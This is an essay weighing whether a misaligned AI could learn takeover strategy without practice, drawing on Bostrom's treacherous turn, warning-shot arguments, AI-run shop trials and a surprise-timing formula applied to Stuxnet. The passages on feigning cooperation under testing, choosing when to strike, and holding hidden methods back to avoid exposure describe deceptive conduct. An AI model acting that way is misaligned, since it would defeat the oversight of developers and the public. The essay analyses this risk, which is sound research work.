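# Learning Strategy by Real-World Trial: Cost, Exposure, Irreversible Failure and the Feasibility of AI Takeover

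## The argument that a would-be dominant AI could not practise

An AI takeover is an event in which one or more AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. Most of the worry concerns misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. Money, computers and influence over institutions help with almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal has a reason to acquire them and to stop people from taking them back, even if it is not hostile to anyone. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith makes the case for this risk in six steps, each conditional on the ones before it. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route before 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He considers systems that can make and carry out plans, understand what power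 over people would do for those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as military and political strategy, business strategy and persuasion.

Whether a takeover would succeed depends on everyone else's strength as well as the AI's. A decisive strategic advantage is a position from which an actor could take control of the world if it tried. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have been enough to take over the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may be much harder than destruction, because the winner may also have to be safe from later attacks. Carlsmith's 2024 essay *On first critical tries in AI alignment* separates a single AI that could take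 over alone from a set of AIs that could do it only by acting together.

People mostly get good at strategy by trying things and seeing what happens. A young union negotiator opens too high, watches the employer's side walk out, and opens lower the next year. After twenty years she can tell a bluff from a real deadline, though she would have trouble writing down how. A general who survives a botched river crossing plans the next one differently. A real-world trial is an action that someone takes at least partly to learn whether a method works, as opposed to simulating or imagining it. An AI that wanted to dominate people would need both the negotiator's and the general's skills, and it is not obvious how it would get the repeated trials they needed to learn them.

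### Why games are a poor guide

Game-playing programs can practise as much as they need through self-play, in which a program plays against itself, adjusts after each result and starts again from the opening position. A lost game uses a moment of computing time, and no rival learns anything from it. Quanta Magazine (2018) reported that AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, used this method to go from the bare rules of chess and its Japanese variant, shogi, to beating the best specialised programs. The essay *Limits to Learning*, which contains the fullest statement of the argument examined here, notes that the related program AlphaGo Zero surpassed in days what human Go players had accumulated over centuries, and attributes this to "virtually unlimited data" from self-play. A failed war or coup cannot be restarted from the same position, because the losing army is gone, or the plotters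 are in prison and the government has changed its guards.

A second difference between Go and the real world, described in geohot's *There is no hard takeoff* (2023), is that a model of the real world has to include the other players, who have computing power of their own and may be using it to model you. The rules of Go are fixed and do not include the opposing computer. geohot argues that nobody will figure those players out from self-play without a staggering advantage. Noam Brown, a researcher on game-playing AI, made a related complaint in 2018, quoted in Mind Matters (2021): "Most real-world strategic interactions involve hidden information."

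Hidden information alone probably doesn't prevent practice, since Brown's own poker programs coped with hidden cards. But a program can play millions of hands of poker because the game has written rules, which a coup does not. A system that simulated a coup a million times might learn only how the simulated officers behave, and real officers may behave differently.

### The premises, and what rests on what

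Set out in order, the argument runs:

1. Skill in conflict and politics depends on feedback from action.
2. Action in these fields is costly, visible to opponents, and sometimes final.
3. So an AI that aimed at domination could not practise the skill.
4. So any decisive attempt would be a first attempt.
5. So takeover is less feasible than the AI's general intelligence would suggest, or visible failures come before it.

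Premises 1 and 2 are independent and each needs its own evidence, but step 3 depends on both. The resources that trials consume would not matter if reasoning could replace experience, which is disputed, and needing trials would be no handicap if they took few resources and could be run in private. Step 3 also requires an unlisted premise that nothing can substitute for open trial, including simulation, private rehearsal or a job advising a political campaign. A good part of the disagreement depends on whether that premise is true.

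Step 4 follows from step 3 only if a takeover has one decisive part. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) describes two ways superhuman AI might end up in control. It could destroy humanity rapidly, or it could gradually accumulate power and resources because its greater intelligence lets it acquire them more easily than people can. The argument applies strongly to the rapid route but much less to the gradual one, where the AI can learn from each small gain. Step 5 also requires an assumption about how first attempts tend to go.

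Premise 2 combines three different obstacles, namely cost, exposure and final loss. Enough money overcomes cost. Exposure is what an opponent learns from an attempt about the method or the intentions behind it, and it hurts only if the opponent draws the right conclusion and acts on it. No amount of money can reverse a final loss. Accepting one of these obstacles gives no particular reason to accept the others.

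A reader can find every step of this argument plausible and still doubt its conclusion, because the probabilities multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gives 80% to premise 1, 80% to premise 2 given premise 1, and 80% to each of the two unlisted assumptions given the steps before it. Those assumptions are that open trial has no substitute and that takeover has a single decisive part. The chance that all four hold is then about 41%.

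### Where the argument came from

The argument began as a reversal of one made by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his long 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, argues that people could probably learn to make powerful AI safe if they had a century and "unlimited retries", as science usually does, but that they will have to succeed on the "first critical try". Yudkowsky has since made the same point using space probes as an example, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. Several readers asked why the same handicap would not apply to the AI.

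One of them replied within about a week in *Contra EY*, which objects that Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI designs deadly molecular machines and has them built, tacitly assumes that the AI needs no trial and error. *Contra EY* looks at how long new technologies took when inventors had little to build on. The Wright brothers needed four years to make a working aeroplane, and mass manufacture took another 23. Submarines took 63 years to get from proof of concept to sinking a warship. From cases like these, the essay estimates that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could do without human hands. A commenter replied that some of these gaps, such as the one for submarines, reflect lack of interest more than difficulty, and that seems right. The cases also come from engineering, where there is no opponent to resist or to be warned by a failed test.

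*Limits to Learning* applies the point to conflict, arguing that an AI would have to collect the data for something as unprecedented as taking over the world "by trying and conspicuously failing". The essay considers the objection that a superintelligence would collect its data discreetly, and asks how it would know how to do that without experience or something to imitate. It draws a comparison with AlphaZero, which we can predict will win without predicting its moves, but only because we know it has trained on enough relevant games.

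This is a good objection, but it may rule out too much, since some human plotters succeed at the first coup they attempt. They presumably had precedents to imitate, but an AI trained on the written record has those precedents too. The objection therefore depends on how far a takeover of the whole world differs from anything in that record, and *Limits to Learning* mostly asserts, rather than shows, that the difference is large.

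The blogger titotal gave the shortest version of this argument in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (2024). A plotting AI would have to work out how and when to strike, and many of the quantities involved "simply cannot be known without massive experimentation (which risks exposure)". An AI that held off on experimenting would have to guess them.

None of these papers concludes that people are safe. *Limits to Learning* calls a slow rise of AI the main threat, with groups of artificial agents running part of the economy until people can no longer manage without them. *Contra EY* is bleaker, predicting that an AI will spend decades persuading people to let it run their supply chains and its own complex experiments, then destroy humanity once it no longer needs human help. On that forecast, the AI can learn by trial and error with people's help, without anyone seeing a failed attack.

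### The treacherous turn

Bostrom had already drawn nearly the opposite lesson from much the same facts. He argued that developers could not make sure an AI was friendly by testing it in a closed environment and releasing it only if it behaved well, a common proposal among those who objected to his fears. An unfriendly AI would also have reason to behave well, since that would get it released. With enough foresight, it would cooperate while it was weak, and increasingly so as it became more capable, then strike without warning once humans could no longer stop it. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. He also allowed for a version without long deception, in which an AI serves people in good faith until it discovers a new way of satisfying its goal that they would hate.

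The first version keeps premise 2 in full. Failed attempts are visible and may be final, so a patient AI makes none. *Limits to Learning* predicts conspicuous failures because an AI has to learn, whereas Bostrom expects none because an AI can foresee how much such a failure would harm it.

If he is right, we learn little from a clean record. An observer might think there is a 10% chance that a system is misaligned, and expect a misaligned system to behave well under observation nine times in ten and an aligned one always. Seeing good behaviour should then lower the 10% to about 9%. If misaligned systems *always* behaved well while weak, seeing good behaviour should not change the estimate at all. This is awkward for the theory, because hardly anything people could observe beforehand would count against it.

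The treacherous turn is also difficult for the AI. It must hold back through every test and then judge correctly that it has become strong enough, with no trial of strength to check its estimate against. Here titotal disagrees with Bostrom, arguing that estimates of something so complicated will vary and that some AIs will be badly overconfident. In a simple simulation of many such plotters, the most overconfident one attacks first and too early. The result would be a warning shot, a failed or limited harmful act by an AI that alerts people to a larger danger.

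### Three claims that come apart

Discussions of this subject often conflate three claims that can each be true without the others: that an AI could not practise, that its first attempt would fail, and that people would get a warning.

An AI that cannot practise might still win. The essay *Set Sail For Fail?* doubts that any system could predict the real world well enough to set off a civil war by some reliable series of actions. For the sake of argument, it also rules out advanced nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement, and persuasion beyond that of the most skilled con artist. It still argues that something like a large company whose staff shared their thoughts and worked a hundred times faster would be enough to threaten humanity, given time. A fast actor can notice that a plan is going wrong and change it before slower opponents have responded, so it gets some practice during its first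 attempt.

A state considering a nuclear first strike faces a similar problem. In Luisa Rodriguez's interview on AI and nuclear deterrence, her guests argue that no state can test a real first strike against its actual target, which makes confidence in one nearly impossible, and that even a strike with a 95% chance of working would be an enormous gamble. But an untested strike might still work, so the lack of a test deters only attackers who care about the odds.

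A plan that would fail also gives no warning if nobody tries it. titotal concedes that this could happen if takeover looked hard enough, because even the reckless early systems would then prepare for so long that more capable ones would arrive and act first.

The hope that failed attempts would warn people is also hard to reconcile with the claim that an AI cannot practise. An AI that never practises because the risk is too great produces no failed attempts for people to notice, and any they did notice would show that practice was possible despite the risk. Both reassurances can hardly hold for a single AI, but they might hold for several if a rash one attacked early and put people on guard against a patient one, which is what titotal expects to happen.

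## What a real trial costs, and how far reasoning can replace it

Suppose a prime minister calls an early election because she thinks short campaigns favour the party in power. The attempt uses up money, her staff's energy and the rest of her current term. She waits weeks for the result, and perhaps years to find out whether the new parliament was worth having. If she wins, the reason may be the short campaign or a scandal that hit the opposition on the last weekend. She probably changed her slogan and tax plan as well, so even after a landslide she would not know which of her choices to repeat.

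Anyone learning from a real-world trial therefore has to supply the resources, wait for the outcome, allow for noise in it, and work out which decision caused it. Money can buy the resources, but it helps with the other three only where someone can pay to run many trials at once, which a political party can do with leaflets but not with general elections.

Thinking faster does little to shorten the wait for a trial's results. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares expect an AI to need far fewer experiments than people do, but they concede this point in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare research to a three-hour shopping trip in which the ride to the shop and back on horseback takes two hours. A car ten times as fast as the horse would cut the trip to 72 minutes, but no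 car could cut it to less than an hour, because the shopping itself takes that long. In politics, most of the time goes on waiting that faster thinking can't shorten, because voters go to the polls on a fixed day and a new law takes months to start bothering people. Manufacturing has similar delays. *Contra EY* quotes an estimate that a complex chip takes 14 to 24 weeks to pass through a factory that already has the right machines.

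Even a clear result does not show which decision caused it. To find out, an experimenter would vary the slogan, the tax plan and the election date independently and at random over many elections. But a party wants to win the next election, so it changes everything it thinks is wrong at once. It then learns only whether the whole package worked, and its members can argue for years about why.

### The arithmetic of noise

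Noise is the easiest of these costs to put numbers on. Suppose a strategist has two methods, one of which wins 50% of its contests and the other 60%, and she does not know which is which. By the usual standards in statistics, she accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of finding one that exists (the power). The number of trials she needs of each method is roughly

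n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. For 50% against 60%, the square bracket is 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49 and the divisor is 0.01, which gives 385. A slightly more careful version of the formula gives 388, so she needs about 390 trials of each method, or 780 altogether. For 20% against 80%, the bracket is 0.32 and the divisor is 0.36, and about seven trials of each are enough. (The approximation is loose for numbers this small, and the more careful version gives ten.)

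The formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials. At four contests a year, which is a lot for anything as large as a strike or a leadership fight, the waits are as follows.

| Success rates compared | Trials of each method | Years at four contests a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | about 1,560 | 780 |
| 50% and 60% | about 390 | 195 |
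| 50% and 70% | about 90 | 45 |
| 50% and 90% | 17 | 8.5 |
| 20% and 80% | 7 | 3.5 |

A strategist can find out within a few years that one method is hopeless and another is good. Finding out that one method is only slightly better than another would take 195 years, and by then the opponents, laws and weapons would have changed so much that the answer would be useless.

These are a scientist's standards, and someone who only has to choose between methods needs less evidence. If the strategist tries each method 35 times and adopts whichever did better, she will pick the 60% method about 80% of the time, but the trials still take more than 17 years. Between a 20% method and an 80% method, she gets the same reliability from one trial of each, tossing a coin if both win or both lose. If old records already establish that the familiar method wins half its contests, she has to test only the new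 one, and can meet the scientific standard with 194 trials over nearly 50 years. A vote share or a casualty count also carries more information than a win or loss. Under any of these rules, though, a few trials are enough to detect only large effects.

The same limit applies to people. A politician who fights four serious contests a year for 30 years has 120 of them. If she tried two methods sixty times each and kept careful records, she could distinguish a method that wins 50% of the time from one that wins 74%, but she couldn't detect a much smaller difference. Any finer skill she has therefore cannot come from counting her wins. She may have learned it from older colleagues or from smaller signals within each contest, as the union negotiator learned to tell a bluff from a real deadline. She may also be less skilled than she thinks. An AI with no contests of its own would be short of win-loss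 evidence, but its human opponents mostly are too. Its real disadvantage would be missing the smaller signals, if nobody had recorded them.

### The case that practice is indispensable

*Contra EY* makes this case for engineering, using examples of slow invention. It argues that the teams that worked very fast were drawing on decades of other people's trials. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, and Moderna had a first batch of its Covid vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. The Wright brothers had almost nothing to learn from, but by the 1940s designers had a generation of aeroplanes to study.

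This distinction applies quite well to politics, though it helps the AI as much as it hurts it. An AI planning an ordinary campaign would be in Lockheed's position, with a long written record of elections, strikes and civil wars to draw on, while one planning to take control of every government would be in the Wright brothers' position. The essay's estimate of 30 years applies poorly, because much of that time goes on factories, robots and supply chains, which an AI doesn't need in order to persuade a minister. But political lessons can go out of date in a way that engineering lessons don't. Miners might now accept an offer they refused in 1903, even though a wing that failed that year would still fail today.

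One commenter on the essay agreed that an AI would need a lot of trial and error to develop a major technology, but doubted that it would be as slow as people are. The commenter thought that the need for secrecy might hold it back a great deal, and that with human cooperation it should work much faster than human researchers. If so, trials are harder for an AI that is hiding its purpose than for one that can openly ask for a laboratory.

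Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues more broadly against the idea that AI systems could become superhuman at everything by doing AI research inside a data centre. He thinks it is impossible to get good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise on. Most of their data is writing *about* activities, such as descriptions, commentary and advice, and a model trained on it learns to give advice that looks good. Reed's example is Dominion, a card game with plenty of strategy advice online. He thinks Anthropic's Claude can write about the game much better than it can play. He compares training on such writing to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is his main exception, because there the text is the work itself.

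Reed argues that for some tasks no examples can exist in advance, so it would not help that better AI systems learn more from each example. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, he says that people reveal what they want by what they do in a market, and that until someone makes them an offer there is no fact for a data centre to collect or simulate. He also describes playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes around twelve hours. He spends weeks working out his strategy before each game, but about five minutes in, it no longer bears any relation to what is happening.

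Reed warns readers that his claims are "bombastic", and the board game story supports them less than he wants. It is good evidence that detailed plans made in advance are of little use, but a strong player would also drop the plan after five minutes and would then play well. Reed doesn't conclude that AI can never acquire such skills. He expects it to acquire them slowly, by working throughout the economy. The obstacle he describes is serious for an AI shut away from the world, but companies are putting AI to work in it.

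In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor illustrate how slow learning from real-world trials might be. AlphaZero needed a few hours of self-play, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to improve through a similar loop. Better software let the cars drive in harder conditions, and those drives supplied data for improving the software further. Safety limited how much larger each round could be than the last. They add that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so the loop may have to run separately in each industry or even each firm. They also think societies probably won't let anyone rapidly scale up experiments on people or organisations, for example with drugs or economic policy.

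Part of the delay with cars came from concern for people on the road. A misaligned AI might not share that concern, in which case only fear of how others would respond to a failed trial would hold it back. Two decades may therefore be too long an estimate for such an AI. It would also have no permits, test tracks or insurers.

### The reply that practice is only a source of information

In *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, Ruthenis argues that practice has no special power. Ruthenis treats a skill as a collection of rules of thumb for achieving a goal in a given environment. Knowing the environment and the goal is enough to work out these rules, on this view, without the trials that others think indispensable. If you already know how the environment responds to every action, you gain no information by trying one, because you could have worked out the result. Someone who has just heard the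 rules of noughts and crosses can see that the centre square is a good opening without playing a game. Practice matters, Ruthenis argues, because it is often the easiest way to find out how an environment works, and a superintelligent AI would be better than we are at finding out by other means.

This seems logically right, but it leaves out the work of computing. The rules of chess are complete and simple, and the best move in any position follows from them, yet nobody can work it out for every position. AlphaZero's practice games were a way of doing that computation, and gave it no information that wasn't already in the rules. A planner with perfect knowledge of politics would face the same kind of computation on a far larger scale.

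The bigger difficulty is that nobody gives a politician the rules. One critic in the comments called the essay's target a straw man, arguing that people who stress practice don't reject theory and only insist on some contact with reality. Another used pinball as a test. No intelligence could play expertly on a particular machine after seeing only a photograph, because the photograph doesn't show the hidden flaws in the bumpers or the unevenness of the table. But a player with good cameras would not need the thousands of games a person needs. It could roll the ball over every part of the table at different speeds and take measurements. The second critic presented this as a refutation, but Ruthenis took it as agreement, because measuring a table is not the same as practising the game.

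They seem close to agreeing, but still differ on how many trials an AI would need and whether those trials would resemble what it was preparing for. Ruthenis holds that engineers could in principle build a working rocket on the first attempt, after small experiments that involved no rockets, but don't because it would cost too much. Ruthenis also points to AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that learned to predict the shapes of proteins from data biologists already had.

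*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives two more cases in which reasoning came long before trial. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel, 41 years before any rocket reached space, and Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI warns that it selected these examples and that a full list of such predictions might look much worse. Both men also showed only that something was possible, and other people then had to develop the rockets through trials that included crashes.

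Yudkowsky and Soares focus more on how much an AI could learn from each experiment. It might find the answer in old observations. For example, Einstein's general theory of relativity had already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not, before astronomers tested it on new data during the eclipse of 1919. Yudkowsky and Soares count that test as eight years late. An AI might also replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones, or take its ten best guesses and build something that works whichever of them is true. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project, which people expected to take 15 years and $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Those savings of 13% in time and 10% in money are modest, but researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods, so the speed-up at the end was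 much larger.

Another of their examples is the space probe. Because engineers can't cheaply test one in space, they think much harder before launch than programmers do before releasing an app. Yudkowsky uses space probes in *Irretrievability* to warn about first tries, but the two points are compatible, since care can raise the odds of success without making them good.

It is doubtful how much of this applies to politics. Unlike political behavior, Mercury's orbit was the same for everyone who observed it and did not change when Einstein published his theory. The method that transfers best is probably choosing a plan that works under all ten guesses, because it requires less knowledge of people.

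### What research on experts adds

Experience doesn't always produce skill, even in people. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala reviews research on human experts to see what it implies for AI, and cites a comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau. Weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters perform well, while court judges, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts perform badly. Weather forecasters face the same task repeatedly and quickly find out whether they were right, whereas intelligence analysts may face a new kind of task each time and often never find out.

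The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whose work Sotala also uses, add that people can learn only in fields with stable regularities. They rate the regularity of long-term political forecasting at practically zero. They class warfare with poker because in both, the best moves reliably improve your chances but you can still lose.

This weakens the argument that an AI could not practise. The argument's first premise is that skill in conflict and politics depends on feedback from action, but where feedback is poor, experienced people are not much better than novices. An AI that cannot practise long-range political strategy might not lose much by it, and its opponents can't practise it either. The premise is strongest for skills such as commanding troops or bargaining, which people do learn from practice.

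Sotala also points out that it is possible to get feedback without acting. Serious chess players spend more time studying published games, guessing each grandmaster's next move and then looking it up, than playing live opponents. An AI could do the same with the vast number of human dealings recorded on the internet. Forecasting tournaments give some idea of how much can be learned this way. In the Good Judgment Project, run by the political scientist Philip Tetlock, volunteers estimated the chances of events such as Russian forces entering Kharkiv by a given date. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.5, the best forecasters scored 0.25 in the first year, against 0.37 for the others. By the end of the second year they had improved to 0.07, without taking part in any of the events.

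Forecasting accuracy falls towards chance for events three to five years away. It is also easier to predict whether an army will move than to make it move. Sotala himself concludes that no AI could write a single plan for world conquest that covered every possibility. He thinks an AI might still win by adapting faster than its opponents, as a good game player does.

### An ultimatum to a coalition partner

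Suppose two parties govern in coalition. The larger one wants a budget that the smaller one dislikes, and its leader is thinking of telling the smaller party's leader to vote for it by Friday or the coalition ends. She wants to know whether he would give in.

Much of the answer follows from the structure of the situation, as Ruthenis would expect. If the smaller party has lost half its support in the polls since the last election, it would lose about half its seats in a new one, so its leader has a strong reason to back down. A rival who is calling him weak would give him a reason to hold out. If a third party would take him into a different government, the threat gives him little reason to back down. A careful outsider can work out this much from newspapers and the party's rulebook without ever having issued an ultimatum.

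Past cases can give a rough estimate. If the smaller party gave in to 24 of 40 comparable ultimatums, that suggests a 60% chance, give or take about 15 percentage points. An AI could try to narrow the range by reading every account of those 40 crises, but those accounts could mislead it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health software company Epic, that looked accurate in the company's own tests and then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Accounts of political crises have the same flaw, because journalists and memoirists write most of them afterwards and tend to remember a leader who backed down as having looked nervous beforehand. A system trained on those accounts may become very good at using hindsight to predict the outcomes of past crises without getting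 any better at predicting the outcome of the current one.

Reed's point is that the partner may not have decided yet. He will make up his mind on Thursday night after talking to his members of parliament, and the wording of the ultimatum will affect what they tell him. Nobody can infer a decision that doesn't exist yet from older data, not even a prime minister who has spent twenty years in coalitions. She has the narrower advantage of having watched this man bluff before, over smaller things, so she knows what he does with his hands. An AI assistant that had sat in on the same meetings might know that too.

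She could also stop trying to predict him, which is the last method Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. If she quietly secures enough votes from another party before she speaks, she gets her budget whatever he does. She has to make some concessions, and this works only because there is another party she can ask.

In this example, Ruthenis has the stronger argument about principle, but the defenders of practice are more persuasive about particular people. An outsider can reason from public facts to a useful probability, perhaps 60% or 70%, and long acquaintance improves that estimate somewhat. An AI would do about as well as a clever newcomer to parliament. For a world takeover, it would not have 40 comparable cases to reason from, and the structure of the situation would be partly unknown, because nobody has seen how governments and armies behave when an AI tries to displace them all.

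### Two shops run by AI agents

Running a shop takes some strategy, and companies have let AI systems try it with real money. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems for safety, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The AI chose the stock, looked up products on the web, set the prices and had to avoid going bankrupt. The shop lost money, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, and employees talked the AI into selling them tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their value.

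In a second phase, Anthropic used more powerful models and better tools, including customer-tracking software, and opened more machines in New York and London. Weeks with a loss became rare. It is hard to know which change caused the improvement, because Anthropic kept altering the set-up and admits that there was no clean break between the phases. The prime minister had the same trouble separating the effects of her slogan and her tax plan. Anthropic's staff also did much of the learning by seeing what had gone wrong and rebuilding the system in response, which an AI with a secret aim would have to do for itself.

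The mistakes were cheap. The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) puts the losses at just over $1,000. In a simulation such as *AutoVend* (2026), where an agent runs 20 vending machines for 180 days, the only expense would have been computing time.

Andon Labs ran a higher-stakes trial in April 2026, when it opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the AI in charge, Luna, received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Fortune (2026) reported that in Andon's shops and cafés, a lead agent acts as chief executive, other agents handle purchasing and customers, and people do the physical work. Luna advertised jobs, held interviews and hired staff. It also muddled their schedules and bought far too much stock,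 as the title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) suggests. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. An early account, *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, put revenue at only $2,000.

One of the founders, Backlund, said that Luna could manage buying, pricing and staffing as separate tasks, but that "a strategic element" might be missing. One possible reason is that a shop's strategy is tested much less often than its stock or prices, so its effect is harder to separate from noise. A shopkeeper finds out within weeks that she has too many candles, and she learns something about her prices whenever a customer picks up a jar of honey and puts it back. She finds out whether the street needed a shop like hers about once per lease. But many human owners also have slow first months, and $2,000 in sales is too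 little to show that Luna was worse at strategy than they are.

The customers could also learn by trial. The OECD entry describes people in offices and newsrooms manipulating the AI into giving away stock and making illegal offers. Anyone who found a story that worked could try it again the next day or pass it on to a colleague.

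## How using a method teaches the opponent to counter it

Trying a method openly against an opponent gives the opponent evidence of how it works and a chance to counter it. Customers who used a persuasive story to get tungsten cubes from Anthropic's shop at a loss to the shop could reuse the story only until the staff noticed and changed the system, and each sale left Anthropic with a record of how the customer had done it. Or suppose a union calls a strike on the eve of a public holiday for the first time and catches an airline with no spare crews. If the union tries again next year, the airline will probably have crews waiting.

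Some methods still work after the opponent understands them. Shops have held sales for generations, and customers still come even though they know why the shops do it. A general who is good at moving supplies doesn't get worse at it when the enemy finds out. Exposure hinders practice only if the method depends on the opponent's ignorance and the opponent could block it once he understood it. (A failed attempt may also reveal hostile intentions, which is a separate loss.) How much this would hamper an AI depends on how far dominating people relies on tricks and how far it relies on competence like the general's.

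### When to spend a surprise

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), the political scientist Robert Axelrod argued that using a double agent, cracked code, spy or new weapon may reveal it to the opponent, so its owner has to decide whether to use it now or save it for a more important occasion. He illustrated this with a dice game in which players pay to stay in while waiting for a good roll. On average, a player who accepts any roll wins $7, one who waits for at least a three wins $8.25, and one who holds out for a six loses $3.

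With his colleague Rumen Iliev, he later turned the idea into a formula for attacks on computer systems. Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), have in mind an attacker who knows of a software flaw that the software's makers haven't found. Each year brings an occasion for using it, and the importance of that occasion is the stakes, s. The attacker can see this year's stakes and knows how often each level comes up, but cannot predict next year's. The best policy is to choose a threshold, T, and use the method only in years when the stakes reach it. G(T) is the average stakes in those years, and so the average gain from a use. The formula needs three more quantities:

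- Stealth, S, is the probability that the method still works next year if the attacker uses it now.
- Persistence, P, is the probability that it still works next year if the attacker does not use it now.
- The discount rate, w, is how much a gain next year counts compared with the same gain today. At 0.9, a dollar next year counts as 90 cents.

Let V be the value of owning the method. In a year when the stakes reach T, the owner gains G(T) and has a chance S of still owning something worth V next year, which comes to G(T) + wSV. In any other year the owner gains nothing now but has the better chance P of keeping the method, which comes to wPV. Weighting the two by how often they happen gives

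V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

and collecting the terms in V on one side gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) G(T) ÷ [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) w(P − S)]

Suppose persistence is 0.8, stealth is 0.1, the discount rate is 0.9, and a die roll sets each year's stakes from 1 to 6. With a threshold of 3, four of the six rolls qualify and their average is 4.5, so the numerator is 3. The denominator is 0.28 + 0.42 = 0.70, so V is about 4.29. No other threshold gives a higher V. If the six faces are instead worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the best threshold rises to 16.

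| The attacker uses the method on | Value with stakes 1 to 6 | Value with stakes 1 to 32 |
|---|---|---|
| any roll | 3.85 | 11.5 |
| the top five faces | 4.14 | 12.8 |
| the top four faces | **4.29** | 14.3 |
| the top three faces | 4.20 | 15.7 |
| the top two faces | 3.74 | **16.3** |
| the top face only | 2.60 | 13.9 |

Using the method now lowers the chance of having it next year from P to S, so each use reduces future value by w(P − S)V. The attacker should act only when the stakes exceed that loss. With stakes of 1 to 6, the loss is 0.63 × 4.29, or 2.7, so the attacker should act at stakes of 3 but not 2. With the doubling stakes, the loss is 10.3, so the attacker should pass up stakes of 8. But an attacker who waits for stakes of 16 has about a 29% chance of never using the method, because someone may fix the flaw before stakes that high arise.

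Waiting is therefore favoured when stealth is low, persistence is high, and the stakes are usually small but occasionally very large. If stealth in the first example were 0.7 instead of 0.1, the attacker should use the method on any roll. If persistence in the second were 0.3 instead of 0.8, the best threshold would be 4 instead of 16. Axelrod and Iliev point out that persistence falls when more people are searching for the same flaws, so a busy market for these flaws leads to earlier attacks.

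Takeover is an extreme case of unequal stakes. If the top face of the die were worth 1,000 instead of 32, the best policy would be to use the method only when that face came up. An AI that reasoned this way would hide its best methods for as long as it could, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, and would get no practice with them. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that defenders would be wrong to judge their own weaknesses by what happens when the stakes are low or moderate.

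### Stuxnet

Axelrod and Iliev's main example of a method that was worth using early is the computer worm Stuxnet. It infected the control system of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges there. They infer that its persistence was low because it relied on four undiscovered flaws. If an attack needs all four flaws, and each has a 90% chance of lasting another year, the attack has a 66% chance of still working after that year.

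The designers put a great deal of effort into stealth. The worm damaged the centrifuges gradually while the control panel kept showing normal speeds, and nobody detected it for 17 months. The stakes were also high, since a delay was worth far more before Iran could build a nuclear weapon than afterwards. All three considerations favoured acting soon. Axelrod and Iliev estimate that the attack caused a delay of about six months.

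Then the code escaped by accident. Axelrod and Iliev suspect that the planners had not given enough weight to the consequences of an escape. The attack broke a precedent against sabotaging industry by computer. The Iranians learned from it, but it also alerted the people in charge of critical infrastructure in the United States and elsewhere that their own control systems were vulnerable.

The formula's agreement with history is weaker evidence for it than it appears. Iran's later attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco had poor stealth, which should have favoured waiting. Axelrod and Iliev explain that Iran acted quickly because the stakes must have been high, as it wanted to show that it was not passive. But if nobody can measure the stakes, they can be assumed to be whatever would fit the date of an attack. A University of Kent blog post criticised the case studies for never assigning values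 to the variables or using the formula, though it described the concepts as very useful. Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, add that in a polarised political climate every situation seems high-stakes to the people in it. The formula is probably more useful for working out whether each factor favours attacking or waiting than for predicting when anyone will attack.

### What the formula leaves out

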